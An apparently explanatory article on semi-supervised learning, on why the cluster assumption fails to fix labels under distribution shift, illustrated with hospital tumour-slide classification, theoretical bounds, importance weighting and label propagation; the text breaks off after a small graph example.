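# The cluster assumption in semi-supervised learning and why it can fail under distribution shift

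## Semi-supervised learning and the kinds of distribution shift

Semi-supervised learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to classify things from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. It suits problems where raw data are easy to collect but labelling takes experts' time. To use the unlabelled examples, a method has to assume something about how they are arranged, most often that examples in the same cluster belong to the same class. Most methods also assume that the labelled data, the unlabelled data and the cases met in later use all come from the same distribution. When this second assumption fails, researchers call it distribution shift.

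### Tumour slides from several hospitals

Pathologists check whether breast cancer has spread by looking at thin, stained slices of lymph node under a microscope. To help them, a hospital can scan the slides, cut the scans into small square patches, and train a classifier, a program that labels each patch as tumour or normal. Patches from slides on which a pathologist has marked the tumour form the labelled set, and patches from unmarked slides form the unlabelled set. Deployment data are the patches the classifier receives once it is in use. Researchers imitate them with a test set, whose labels they use only to count the classifier's mistakes.

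The labelled set is usually tiny by comparison. Camelyon17, a public collection of such slides from five Dutch hospitals, holds 1,000 slides, of which only 50 have tumour annotations, as Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) report in *WILDS*, a benchmark of real distribution shifts. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) explain in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* that annotation takes painstaking work by expert pathologists, while hospitals routinely accumulate unannotated slides. A method that could learn from the other 950 slides would need no annotations for nearly all of its data.

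In the same collection, a classifier's accuracy depends on which hospital the slides come from. Koh and colleagues trained a classifier using only labelled patches from three of the hospitals. It was right on 93.2% of held-out patches from those three and on 70.3% of patches from a hospital absent from training, where guessing would score 50%. They had picked the hospital whose slides looked most unusual, so the 23-point drop is probably closer to the worst case than to the average. Accuracy on another absent hospital was 84.9%, which is slightly inflated because they also used that hospital to decide when to stop training. Moving one of the unusual hospital's ten slides into the training set raised accuracy on the remaining nine from 71.0% to 82.9%, so its patches were not simply harder to classify.

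One labelled slide from the new hospital helped a great deal. Unlabelled slides would be even cheaper, and the hope that they might provide some of the same benefit rests largely on the cluster assumption.

### The cluster assumption and the two moons

The cluster assumption holds that inputs in the same cluster, meaning a dense region separated from others by sparse ones, tend to have the same label. A class may include several clusters, since tumours, for example, come in different forms. Formal versions of the assumption differ in how strict they are, as the next section discusses. In practice, the assumption means placing the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one answer to another, in a region with few examples.

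The usual illustration is "two moons", a drawing of two interlocking crescents of points, where each crescent is one class. Suppose a learner has only one labelled point on each crescent. Many boundaries separate the two points, and the natural guess, a straight line halfway between them, may well cut through both crescents. Adding a few hundred unlabelled points reveals the crescents and the empty, winding gap between them. A boundary drawn along that gap classifies nearly every point correctly. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a small neural network, whose boundary did not follow the crescents when it was trained on only the labelled points. The learner still needs the two labels to tell which crescent is which class, because the unlabelled points only show where the gap runs.

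Semi-supervised methods exploit such gaps in different ways. Label propagation joins similar examples in a graph and spreads the known labels along its edges. In pseudo-labelling, a model assigns labels to unlabelled examples and then trains on those labels as if they were true. Entropy minimisation trains a model to make more confident predictions on unlabelled inputs, which tends to push the boundary away from those inputs. Consistency regularisation penalises a model for changing its prediction when the input changes slightly, such as when the colours of a patch shift.

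Semi-supervised learning can work well when the labelled, unlabelled and test data all come from the same distribution. Oliver and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They kept the labels on 4,000 training images, treated another 41,000 as unlabelled, and tested on images from the same collection. A network trained only on the labelled images had an error rate of 20.3%. Pseudo-labelling reduced this to 17.8%, and a combination of consistency regularisation and entropy minimisation reduced it to 13.1%. These gains were smaller than earlier papers had reported, partly because the researchers tuned the labels-only network as thoroughly as the semi-supervised ones, which makes me trust the gains more.

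*Generalized Distribution-Free Semi-Supervised Learning with Risk Rewrite* (2026) notes that when the cluster assumption is wrong, unlabelled data can make a classifier perform worse than it would with the labelled data alone.

### Four kinds of shift

Write x for an input and y for its label. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each combination, and it splits in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y)

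The distribution p(x) describes how likely each input is, p(y|x) how likely each label is for a given input, p(y) the class proportions, and p(x|y) how inputs are distributed within each class. Any change in p(x, y) is a shift, and the kinds of shift differ in which of these factors stays the same. The source is the distribution the labelled data come from, and the target is the distribution the model must handle after the shift. In the examples here, hospital A is the source and hospital B is the target.

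Under covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. Suppose both hospitals use a pale stain and a dark one, but A uses mostly the pale stain and B mostly the dark one. Suppose also that a patch with a given appearance is equally likely to be tumour at either hospital. The best possible classifier is then the same for both, as *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) points out. A classifier trained at A may still do poorly on dark patches because its training data included so few of them.

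Label shift changes the class proportions, p(y), but not how each class looks, p(x|y). In an invented example, 10% of patches at hospital A are tumour, and cells look crowded in 60% of tumour patches and 20% of normal ones. A crowded patch at A therefore has a 25% chance of being tumour. Hospital B takes referrals of severe cases, so 40% of its patches are tumour. Both classes look the same as at A, but a crowded patch at B has a 67% chance of being tumour, so the best prediction for it changes from normal to tumour. Anyone who knows the new proportions can correct for this with Bayes' theorem. Changed proportions cannot explain the drop on Camelyon17, however, because Koh and colleagues balanced the classes in every split.

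Concept shift is a change in p(y|x). For example, pathologists at A might mark a patch with a few stray tumour cells as tumour, while those at B mark it as normal, so the same image has a different correct label. Unlabelled patches can't reveal this change, however many there are, because they look the same as before. Label shift also changes p(y|x), as the crowded patches showed, so *Shift Happens* (2021) reserves the term concept shift for changes that leave either p(x) or p(y) the same.

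In subpopulation shift, the classes stay the same, but the kinds of example within them change in proportion or new kinds appear. A cancer subtype that is rare at A might be common at B, and "tumour" is the right label for it at both. Koh and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for shifts in which every kind was present in training and only the proportions change. Subpopulation shift often occurs together with covariate shift, because a change in the mix of subtypes also changes the mix of images.

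Label shift and covariate shift are hard to tell apart from unlabelled data. In the invented example, crowded patches make up 24% of the total at A and, after the label shift, 36% at B. They could also make up 36% at B if B merely sampled more crowded tissue and p(y|x) had not changed. A crowded patch would then still have a 25% chance of being tumour, and tumours would make up about 12% of B's patches rather than 40%. The unlabelled data are identical in the two cases, but the most likely label for a crowded patch is tumour under label shift and non-tumour under covariate shift. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) concludes more generally that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift.

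Knowing how the data arose can help in choosing which kind of shift to assume. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) describes the usual causal interpretation, in which covariate shift fits cases where the input causes the label, and label shift fits cases where the label causes the input, as when a disease changes how tissue looks. It adds that without some such assumption, transferring knowledge from a labelled source to an unlabelled target is generally impossible.

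### Inputs the source never contained

The support of a distribution is roughly the region where its data can occur. Precisely, a point is in the support if every neighbourhood of it has positive probability. In the covariate-shift example, both hospitals used both stains, so their supports could coincide. If B switches to a stain that A has never used, many of B's patches fall outside A's support.

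Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the source's p(y|x) is arbitrary wherever the source has no data, because one can assign any value there without changing the source distribution. No labelled patch from A can therefore confirm or refute that p(y|x) "stays the same" for the new stain. People still reasonably call a new stain a covariate shift, but they are relying on outside knowledge that a dye does not alter the disease.

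The distance between hospitals' data also depends on how a model represents their slides. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, examined 20 large networks pretrained on tissue images, which turn each image tile into a list of numbers. They classified each Camelyon tile by a vote among its nearest neighbours, the tiles with the closest lists. The vote identified tiles as tumour or normal with a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over classes) of 0.93 to 0.99, and identified their hospital at 0.91 to 1.00. In seven of the 20 networks, the typical tile lay closer to tiles of the other class from its own hospital than to tiles of its own class from other hospitals.

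That was the worst of their three main collections of tiles. The same was true of one network on one of the other collections, and of none on the other. They also did not test any semi-supervised method. But the finding should worry anyone who plans to infer diagnoses from clusters, because the most prominent clusters in such data may correspond to hospitals. Further training reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), from the company Waiv and the Technical University of Munich, reports that fine-tuning raised the average score of ten networks on an index of robustness to differences between hospitals from 0.72 to 0.87.

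### Which data set differs from which

To interpret an experiment, one needs to know both the kind of shift and which data it affects, since the labeled, unlabeled or test data could each differ from the other two.

| Arrangement | Labelled and unlabelled data | Labelled and deployment data | Unlabelled and deployment data | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled mismatch | Differ | Agree | Differ | Labels from A, unlabelled slides from B, use at A |
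| Adaptation setting | Differ | Differ | Agree | Labels from A, unlabelled slides from B, use at B |
| Unseen shift | Agree | Differ | Differ | Labels and unlabelled slides from A, use at B |

Oliver and colleagues studied a mismatch between the classes in the labelled and unlabelled data. They trained a classifier on six labelled animal classes from CIFAR-10 and tested it on the same six, but drew the unlabelled images from four classes, some of them outside the six. With enough mismatch, training with the unlabelled images could give worse results than training without them. Discarding the unlabelled data is a safe fallback in this setup, because the labelled data match the test data.

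Guo, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Semi-Supervised Learning in Open Environments*, describe a milder version of the retreat, which is to detect and remove the unlabelled examples that do not belong. In the adaptation setting this would be a mistake, because the examples that look out of place beside hospital A's slides come from hospital B, and they are the only evidence about the hospital where the classifier has to work. Guo and colleagues distinguish the two problems, noting that research on domain adaptation mostly concerns a change between training and test data, whereas the shift they survey is within the training data.

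Good results with matching data may not carry over to shifted data either. FixMatch, which combines pseudo-labels with consistency regularisation, became known for its results on labelled and unlabelled images from one distribution. Sagawa and colleagues tried it in the adaptation setting on Camelyon17, with labelled patches from three hospitals and unlabelled patches from the test hospital. It reached 71.0% accuracy, against 82.0% for ordinary training without the unlabelled patches. (Both used random alterations of the images, which account for most of the improvement in ordinary training from an earlier 70%.) Yet FixMatch beat ordinary training in another adaptation setting, where the source was photographs and the target was sketches, and a different self-training method, Noisy Student, reached 86.7% on the same hospital data. Having unlabelled data from the target therefore does not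 by itself determine whether a method will help, and success on sketches is only weak evidence that a method will work on hospital data.

In an unseen shift, both the labelled and unlabelled slides come from A. The unlabelled slides can help refine the boundary between A's clusters, but they contain nothing from B, so a gain measured at A may disappear at B. Sometimes the labelled, unlabelled and test data all differ. Sagawa and colleagues studied such a case using wildlife camera photographs, with a separate set of cameras for each kind of data. The unlabelled images came from 3,215 additional cameras, but none of the methods they tried improved on ordinary training.

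## What the cluster assumption claims, and why it does not settle labels after a shift

The cluster assumption describes how inputs and labels relate within a single distribution. When the labels come from hospital A and the slides to classify come from hospital B, classification also requires matching B's clusters to A's, which the assumption does not cover.

### A formal definition

Seeger proposed in 2000 that two points should have the same label if they are joined by a path that stays where inputs are relatively dense. Rigollet (2007), in *Generalization Error Bounds in Semi-supervised Classification Under the Cluster Assumption*, found two obstacles to using this idea in a proof. Labels are partly random, so even identical inputs may have different labels, and "relatively dense" has no fixed meaning.

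Rigollet dealt with the randomness by considering only the most likely label. If the classes are 0 and 1 and η(x) = p(y = 1|x), the best possible classifier predicts 1 where η(x) is at least ½ and 0 elsewhere. His cluster assumption is that this prediction is the same throughout each cluster. Equivalently, any two inputs in a cluster are at least as likely to have the same label as different ones.

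To define the clusters, he picks a density level λ > 0 and keeps the region where the density p(x) reaches it:

Γ(λ) = {x : p(x) ≥ λ}

The clusters are the connected pieces of this region. They can be recovered from a finite sample if the region has no infinitely thin parts and if pieces closer together than a chosen distance count as one cluster.

The choice of λ affects which points must share a label. Suppose two groups of patches, each with a density of about 1, are joined by a bridge of patches with a density of 0.1. At λ = 0.5 there are two clusters, which may have different labels. At λ = 0.05 the bridge merges them, and the assumption requires one label for all the patches. Rigollet leaves λ to the user, as a measure of how much they trust the assumption. For some data no single λ is suitable, because different clusters only become visible at different levels.

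His definition is weaker than purity, which requires nearly all of a cluster to have the same label. A cluster in which every input has a 55% chance of being tumour satisfies his definition, but the best possible prediction, "tumour" for every input, is wrong 45% of the time.

If the assumption holds, a simple method works well. It estimates Γ(λ) from the unlabelled examples, splits it into connected pieces, and gives each piece the majority label of the labelled examples inside it. When the clusters are known exactly, Rigollet shows that n labelled examples keep the expected excess error, the error beyond that of the best possible classifier, below

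2e^(−nδ²/2)

δ is the smallest value, across all clusters, of a cluster's share of the data times how one-sided its labels are. Two pure clusters of equal size give δ = ½, which makes the bound 1.3% with 40 labels and less than 0.01% with 80. Without clusters, guarantees typically shrink like 1/√n, so doubling the labels would cut the bound by less than a third. Estimating the clusters adds a term that shrinks as the number of unlabelled examples grows.

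These results apply only inside the clusters. Rigollet also proved that unlabelled data do not improve the learning rate outside them, where a classifier has to rely on labelled examples or make no prediction.

Finding the clusters can take a lot of data. *Generalization Bounds For Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Learning With Autoencoders* (2019) restates a result by Singh and colleagues for clusters separated by at least a distance g in N dimensions. Under suitable conditions, a learner with m unlabelled examples can perform as well as one given the clusters if g exceeds a constant times ((log m)²/m)^(1/N). Ignoring the logarithm, halving g multiplies the unlabelled examples needed by 2^N, which is about a thousand in ten dimensions. Raw images have far more dimensions, so in practice success depends heavily on finding a more compact representation in which the clusters can still be found.

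### Smoothness, low-density separation and manifolds

Several related assumptions are often called the cluster assumption. In their survey of the theory, *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*, Mey and Loog (2019) distinguish them as follows.

The smoothness assumption is that inputs close together probably have the same label, but it does not define "close". The cluster assumption is one way to define it, counting two inputs as close if they lie in the same cluster, even at opposite tips of a crescent-shaped one. Mey and Loog treat low-density separation, the requirement that the decision boundary run where inputs are few, as a special case of the cluster assumption, though it leads to different algorithms.

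The manifold assumption has two versions. A manifold is a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional equivalent inside a larger space. For example, each of the two moons is roughly a curve in the plane. In the first version, inputs that are close *along* the manifold have similar label probabilities, which is nearly the cluster assumption. In the second, the inputs lie near some low-dimensional manifold, with no condition on the labels. The second version is not enough to make unlabelled data useful. Mey and Loog describe a proof by Lafferty and Wasserman that, in regression, a learner with only labelled examples can adapt to an unknown manifold and achieve the same worst-case rates as one that works directly on the manifold.

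Some of these assumptions can hold while others fail, even in one dimension. *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (Ben-David, Lu and Pál, 2008) gives an example with two equally common classes that have bell-shaped distributions of standard deviation 1, centred at 0 and 2. Each class is a single clump, so an informal version of the cluster assumption holds. Smoothness holds too, since the probability of class 1 rises gradually, from 45% at x = 0.9 to 55% at x = 1.1. But the combined density has a single peak at x = 1, exactly where the best boundary lies, so low-density separation is badly wrong. Rigollet's assumption also fails at every density level below the peak, because the only cluster includes inputs on both sides of the boundary, where the majority labels differ. The best boundary has an error of 16%. A method that moved the boundary to where data are sparse would give nearly every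 input the same label, for an error near 50%.

A visible gap doesn't guarantee success either. In another of the paper's examples, one class is more spread out than the other, and the combined density has a dip between them. Cutting at the dip produces about a quarter more errors than the best boundary. In a third, more contrived example, it produces about twice as many errors as the best boundary. A learner that ignored the unlabelled data would eventually find the best boundary in all three cases.

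### What unlabelled data can prove without a shift

Ben-David, Lu and Pál also asked how many labels a learner could save by knowing p(x) perfectly, as if from unlimited unlabelled data, without assuming any link between p(x) and the labels. Suppose every patch that scores up to some unknown cut-off is tumour and every patch above it is normal. A learner without unlabelled data can put the cut-off at the highest tumour score it has seen. A learner that knows p(x) can do better by putting the cut-off at the point that halves the data between the highest tumour score and the lowest normal score it has seen. To get the error below 1% with 95% confidence, 300 labels are enough for the first learner and 185 for the second. The saving approaches a factor of two as the required accuracy and confidence rise, and Ben-David and colleagues proved that knowing p(x) can save essentially no more than that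 in the worst case.

Clusters in the scores make no difference here. Stretching and squeezing the line can spread the inputs evenly, and any cut-off on the original line is still a cut-off on the new one. So a cut-off is exactly as hard to learn under a smooth distribution with two obvious clusters as under one with none, unless something links the clusters to the labels.

They conjectured that the saving is at most a constant factor for any family of classifiers. According to Mey and Loog, Darnstädt and colleagues later proved a slightly weaker version for families that contain a perfect classifier and have finite VC dimension. (The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way.) The conjecture is false for families with infinite VC dimension. Golovnev and colleagues found problems where the constant factor grows in proportion to the VC dimension,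 and Mey (2020), in *Assumptions & Expectations in Semi-Supervised Machine Learning*, concludes that it can be arbitrarily large.

Ben-David, Lu and Pál argue that even under Rigollet's assumption, unlabelled data reduces the number of labels needed by at most a factor of about d, the number of input dimensions. This is compatible with Rigollet's exponential rate because he keeps δ fixed as the number of labels grows, whereas their worst case includes clusters where the two labels are almost equally likely. Their argument also gives the labels-only learner a fairly simple set of boundaries. For two clusters, each boundary is a single straight line, which could not separate the two moons. I would therefore not read the result as a limit on how much unlabelled data can help when clusters have complicated shapes.

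In *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?*, Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues (2019) asked when unlabelled data make the excess error shrink at a faster rate as labels accumulate, not just by a constant factor. They assumed that the number of unlabelled examples is a fixed function of the number of labelled ones. If no amount of labelled data can solve a problem in the worst case, adding unlabelled data won't solve it either, because a learner could get the same unlabelled data by collecting more labelled examples and discarding their labels. Knowing p(x) also doesn't improve the rate if the labels in even a small part of the input space can be either class regardless of p(x).

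A strong enough link between inputs and labels does let unlabelled data make the error shrink faster. In one example from Göpfert and colleagues, there are only two possible inputs, and each input's probability of being class 1 equals its share of the data. An input that makes up 60% of the data therefore has a 60% chance of being class 1, so the best classifier assigns class 1 to the more common input. With ℓ labelled examples alone, the excess error shrinks like 1/√ℓ. With another ℓ² unlabelled examples, it shrinks at least as fast as 1/ℓ, and the learner can ignore the labels. Göpfert and colleagues also mixed this problem with one where unlabelled data do not help. For the mixture, unlabelled data improve the rate from 1/√ℓ to 1/ℓ and no further, and the learner still needs labels. They describe their examples as artificial and leave open whether such conditions arise naturally.

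In the two-input example, a shift could mean that the more common input usually belonged to class 0 at a new hospital. The unlabelled data would look the same, and the learner would choose the less likely label for both inputs.

Mey and Loog summarise an argument by Schölkopf and colleagues that p(x) carries no information about p(y|x) when the input causes the label, but can when the label causes the input. This argument makes it harder to justify combining the cluster assumption with covariate shift, because the usual argument for covariate shift is that the input causes the label, which is the case where clusters should be least informative about labels. Unlabelled data may still reduce the overall error in that case, because the overall error depends on which inputs are common.

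### Five premises

Someone who trusts a semi-supervised model on shifted data is relying, usually without spelling it out, on something like this argument:

1. Source clusters are pure: nearly all the inputs in each have the same label.
2. Target clusters are pure.
3. Label correspondence holds: each target cluster is tied to the source cluster that has its true label.
4. The method's measure of similarity reveals these clusters.
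5. The source and target have the same classes.

Therefore, the source labels carry over to the target.

"Tied" here means connected by whatever link the method uses between the data sets, such as overlap, closeness or a learned alignment. The method must also spread a label through each cluster, which depends on a property called expansion.

The cluster assumption, in its pure form, gives premise 1 when applied to the source and premise 2 when applied to the target. Neither premise relates the two distributions to each other. Without a shift, the source and target clusters are the same, so they correspond automatically. That may be why people so rarely state correspondence as a separate premise.

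Different shifts threaten different premises:

| Change from source to target | Premises at risk | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 2, 3, 4 | New inputs fill the gap between two clusters, form a cluster where the source had no data, or differ more by stain than by disease |
| Label shift | 2, 3 | A minority within an impure cluster grows, and may become the majority |
| Concept shift | 2, 3 | A new labelling rule divides a cluster or changes the label of all of it |
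| Subpopulation shift | 3 | A new kind of tumour forms a cluster that resembles the source's normal tissue |
| New or missing classes | 5 | A target cluster has no source cluster with its label, or a source class has no counterpart |

Premise 1 does not appear in the table because it concerns only the source, and held-out source labels can test it. Unlabelled target data can show whether the target has well-separated clusters, but not whether those clusters are pure or which labels they have.

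Label shift is the mildest of these changes if the clusters are pure enough. Each class still looks the same, so raising the overall share of tumours cannot put any in a source cluster that had none. In an impure cluster, however, the class proportions change. In the earlier example, tumours rise from 10% of patches at hospital A to 40% at hospital B, so a cluster that was 95% normal at A is only 76% normal at B. The crowded patches were less pure to begin with, so their majority label changed and correspondence failed.

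Premise 4 depends on the method as well as the data. Even if the tissue satisfied every other premise, a method could still group slides by hospital if it measured distances with one of the hospital-sensitive networks in Grisi and colleagues' study.

### Two worlds with the same data

Correspondence can fail even when all the other conditions hold. Suppose each input is a single number, such as a brightness reading, and each cluster is an interval of width 1 containing half the data. The labelled source has class 0 centred at −1 and class 1 at +1. The unlabelled target has clusters centred at +1 and +3.

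In world A, both classes moved right by 2, as they would if hospital B's scanner added 2 to every reading. In world B, class 1 stayed put and class 0 moved to 3.

| Cluster centre | Source label | Target label in world A | Target label in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Class 0 | No data | No data |
| 1 | Class 1 | Class 0 | Class 1 |
| 3 | No data | Class 1 | Class 0 |

A learner sees the same labelled source data and the same unlabelled target data in both worlds, but every target input has the opposite label. Any classifier is therefore right about each input in exactly one of the worlds, and so

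error in world A + error in world B = 100%

A classifier that labels the target perfectly in one world gets every target label wrong in the other, so no classifier can guarantee an error below 50% in both. A source classifier that predicts class 1 above zero assigns class 1 to the whole target, so its error is 50% in each world. More unlabelled data would not help, because the exact locations of the clusters are already known. Self-training cannot help either, because it would start from the same data in both worlds.

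Premises 1 and 2 hold in both worlds because every cluster is pure. Premises 4 and 5 also hold, because the classes are the same and ordinary distance on the line easily separates the clusters. Only the correspondence is undetermined, and one labelled example from either target cluster would show which world is the real one.

Choosing the explanation in which the data moved least doesn't settle the labels, because the choice depends on how movement is measured. Each class moves by 2 in world A, while one moves by 0 and the other by 4 in world B, so the average distance is 2 in both. World A has the smaller average *squared* distance (4 against 8), but world B has the smaller average square root of distance (1 against about 1.4). Choosing any of these measures means assuming something about how hospitals differ. That assumption may be well founded, for example if an engineer knows how the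 scanners work, but it doesn't come from the unlabelled data.

### Whether covariate shift settles the matter

Assuming covariate shift would rule out world A. If p(y|x) is the same at both hospitals, the target cluster at 1 must be class 1, because the source cluster in the same place is. One could object that a sensible analyst would make this assumption, and that the example therefore allows too much.

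It does not determine the label of the cluster at 3, where the source has no data. In a third world, C, class 1 keeps its cluster at 1 and gains another at 3, while class 0 disappears from the target. Worlds B and C both satisfy covariate shift and produce the same observations, but their labels differ on half of the target data. Any classifier's error rates on that half add up to 100% across the two worlds, so its overall error is at least 25% in one of them. Knowing that class 0 still makes up half the target would rule out world C, but the unlabelled data does not provide this information about the target's labels.

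The covariate shift assumption can also be wrong. If B's scanner adds 2 to every reading, the same number means different things at the two hospitals, and world A is the correct one. An analyst who assumed covariate shift would then mislabel the cluster at 1 with complete confidence. Recalibrating the scanner first would remove the shift, but the analyst would have to know about the scanner's error.

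### Importance weighting

When covariate shift does hold and the source covers the target, a standard method called importance weighting corrects for the change in p(x). It counts each labelled source example in proportion to how much more common its input is in the target:

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

A classifier's average error on the source, weighted by w(x), then equals its ordinary average error on the target. This is because multiplying p_source(x) by w(x) gives p_target(x), and because p(y|x) is unchanged, so the classifier is equally likely to be wrong about a given input on the source and the target.

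Suppose 80% of the patches at hospital A have the pale stain and 20% the dark one, while B has the reverse. A classifier makes errors on 2% of pale patches and 20% of dark ones. Its average error is 5.6% at A and 16.4% at B. The weights are 0.25 for pale patches and 4 for dark ones, and the weighted error at A is

0.8 × 0.25 × 2% + 0.2 × 4 × 20% = 16.4%

So labels from A and unlabelled patches from B are enough to predict the error at B. Training can also use the same weights to give dark patches more influence on the classifier.

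Weighting makes the estimate less precise. Out of 100 labelled patches from A, the 20 dark ones now account for 80% of the total weight. The effective sample size is only about 31, using a common measure that divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. The more the hospitals differ, the more an estimate depends on a few unusual patches.

Importance weighting also has a support condition, which requires p_source(x) to be positive wherever p_target(x) is. Where it fails, the weight would require dividing by zero, and there is no source example to weight. In the two-cluster example, the source cluster at −1 gets weight 0, the one at 1 gets weight 1, and no source example represents the target cluster at 3. A classifier that predicts class 1 only between 0 and 2 has zero weighted source error, but its target error is zero in world B and 50% in world C. The average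 weight is ½ instead of 1, which shows that half of the target is missing from the source but does not show how that half is labeled.

Some difficulties remain even when the supports overlap. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* considers covariate shift in general and concludes that, without strong prior knowledge about the task, performance guarantees are unachievable unless the training samples are prohibitively large. A source may cover the whole target but still contain too few examples in the regions that matter.

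### A bound on the target error

A well-known result from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, does not require covariate shift or overlapping supports. It limits how much worse a classifier can do on the target than on the source. In simplified form, ignoring the error from finite samples, every classifier h in a chosen family satisfies

target error of h ≤ source error of h + D + J

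D measures how much the source and target inputs differ, using pairs of classifiers from this family. Any two classifiers disagree on some fraction of the source inputs and some fraction of the target inputs, and D is the largest difference between those fractions over all pairs. It is half the HΔH-divergence. Unlabelled data are enough to estimate D, because measuring disagreement between classifiers does not require true labels.

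J is the best joint error, the lowest total of source and target error that any single classifier in the family can achieve. Call that classifier h*. The bound follows in three steps:

- On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. Its target error is therefore at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement there.
- Their disagreement on the target exceeds their disagreement on the source by at most D.
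- On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement is at most the sum of their source errors.

Adding these up gives the source error of h, plus D, plus the two errors of h*, which together make J.

Estimating J requires target labels. Suppose each classifier predicts class 1 inside some interval and class 0 outside it. In world B, the interval from 0 to 2 classifies both data sets correctly, so J is zero. In world A, the cluster at 1 has one label in the source and the other in the target. Any classifier must get half of the source or half of the target wrong, or split the mistakes between them, so J is 50%. The observed data are the same in both worlds, so the source error and D are too.

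For the interval from 0 to 2, the source error is zero and D is 50%. The bound is therefore 50% in world B, where the classifier's true error is 0%, and 100% in world A, where the true error is also 100%. The bound holds in both worlds but is very loose in world B. A large bound means that the theorem cannot rule out a high error, not that the classifier will fail. J can also be large when the target is easy to classify. In world A, a simple cut-off at 2 would classify the target perfectly but misclassify half of the source.

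*Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a related bound for a classifier trained on the source, with separate terms for changes in the inputs and in the labelling rule. The input term is twice the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same region. This distance is 50% in the two-cluster example, so the input term alone is 100% and the bound guarantees nothing, even in world B, where the labelling rule is unchanged on the source's data.

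Covariate shift and a small J are not enough together to guarantee success. Worlds B and C both satisfy covariate shift, and J is zero in both, since the interval from 0 to 2 is perfect in world B and the interval from 0 upwards is perfect in world C. A learner still can't tell which interval to use. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves general results of this kind. If either the inputs can be far apart or J can be large, the other assumptions, including covariate shift, do not guarantee success without labelled target data.

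Many adaptation methods try to reduce D by training a network to represent source and target inputs in similar ways. In the two-cluster example, such a method could subtract 2 from every target input, which moves the target clusters exactly onto the source clusters. The measurable terms of the bound, D and the source error of a cut-off at zero, are then zero in both worlds. In world A, J is also zero and the cut-off classifies every target input correctly. In world B, every target cluster lands on a source cluster of the opposite class, so J is 100% and the cut-off misclassifies every target input.

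## Label propagation on a graph when the inputs shift

Label propagation connects target clusters to source clusters through the edges of a graph. One can inspect these edges directly, unlike an alignment inside a trained network, and trace a label from node to node to find where it is first assigned incorrectly.

### Scores as weighted averages

Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, put labelled and unlabelled examples into one graph, as nodes joined by weighted edges. With two classes, 0 and 1, the method runs as follows:

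1. Give each pair of examples i and j a weight W_ij that grows with their similarity. A common choice is W_ij = exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between them and σ sets how quickly similarity fades.
2. Give each labelled node its known label as a score, and keep that score fixed.
3. Replace every other node's score with the average of its neighbours' scores, weighted by W. Repeat until the scores settle.
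4. Assign class 1 to nodes that score above ½ and class 0 to the rest.

The final scores also have a formula. Write f_u for the list of final scores of the unlabelled nodes. Each one equals the weighted average of its neighbours, which means that

D_uu f_u = W_uu f_u + W_ul y_l

W_uu contains the weights between unlabelled nodes, W_ul the weights from unlabelled nodes to labelled ones, and y_l the known labels. D_uu is a diagonal matrix of the unlabelled nodes' total weights, counting their edges to labelled and unlabelled nodes alike. Solving for f_u gives

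f_u = (D_uu − W_uu)^(−1) W_ul y_l

*An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) gives an equivalent formula and the quantity these scores minimise, the sum of W_ij(f_i − f_j)² over all edges. The same difference in score adds much more to this sum across a heavy edge than across a light one. Scores therefore stay nearly level inside a dense cluster and change mostly in the sparse gaps, as the cluster assumption requires.

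The formula has no term for which hospital a patch came from. Patches from both hospitals are in the same graph, and edges of equal weight count equally, whether they connect patches from the same hospital or from different ones. Label correspondence therefore depends entirely on the weights.

### Label spreading

Zhou, Bousquet and colleagues (2003), in *Learning with Local and Global Consistency*, proposed a variant now known as label spreading. It divides each W_ij by the square root of the product of the two nodes' total weights, which gives a matrix S, and then repeats the update

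F ← αSF + (1 − α)Y

Y has a row for each example and a column for each class, with a 1 for each known label and 0 everywhere else. F has the same layout and contains the scores, and each example gets the class with its largest score. The number α, between 0 and 1, controls how much an example's scores depend on its neighbours' scores. The scores converge to F = (1 − α)(I − αS)^(−1)Y, where I is the identity matrix.

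Label propagation never changes a known label. Label spreading only pulls each labelled node towards its original label, so a mislabelled patch surrounded by patches of the other class can take on their label. Zhou and colleagues set α to 0.99, which makes the pull weak. On the two moons, with one label per crescent, the labels spread along the crescents, and after 400 rounds the scores clearly separated the two crescents. On images of handwritten digits, the method also made fewer errors than two standard supervised classifiers. In all of these tests, the labelled and unlabelled examples came from the same collection, so the results don't measure how the method performs under a shift.

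A theorem by Cai and colleagues has "label propagation" in its title but concerns consistency regularisation, not either of these algorithms.

### A chain of four patches

Suppose a graph consists of four patches in a row, A–u1–u2–B. A and B are labelled patches from the source hospital, where A is normal (class 0) and B is tumour (class 1). The two patches between them are unlabelled, but u1 is actually normal and u2 is tumour. The outer edges have weight 1, and the edge between u1 and u2, which crosses the gap between the classes, has weight 0.1.

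If both unlabelled patches start at 0.5, the first round of averaging gives u1 a score of (1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5)/1.1, or 0.045, and u2 a score of 0.955. The second round gives 0.087 and 0.913, and the scores soon settle at 0.083 and 0.917, which give both patches the correct label.

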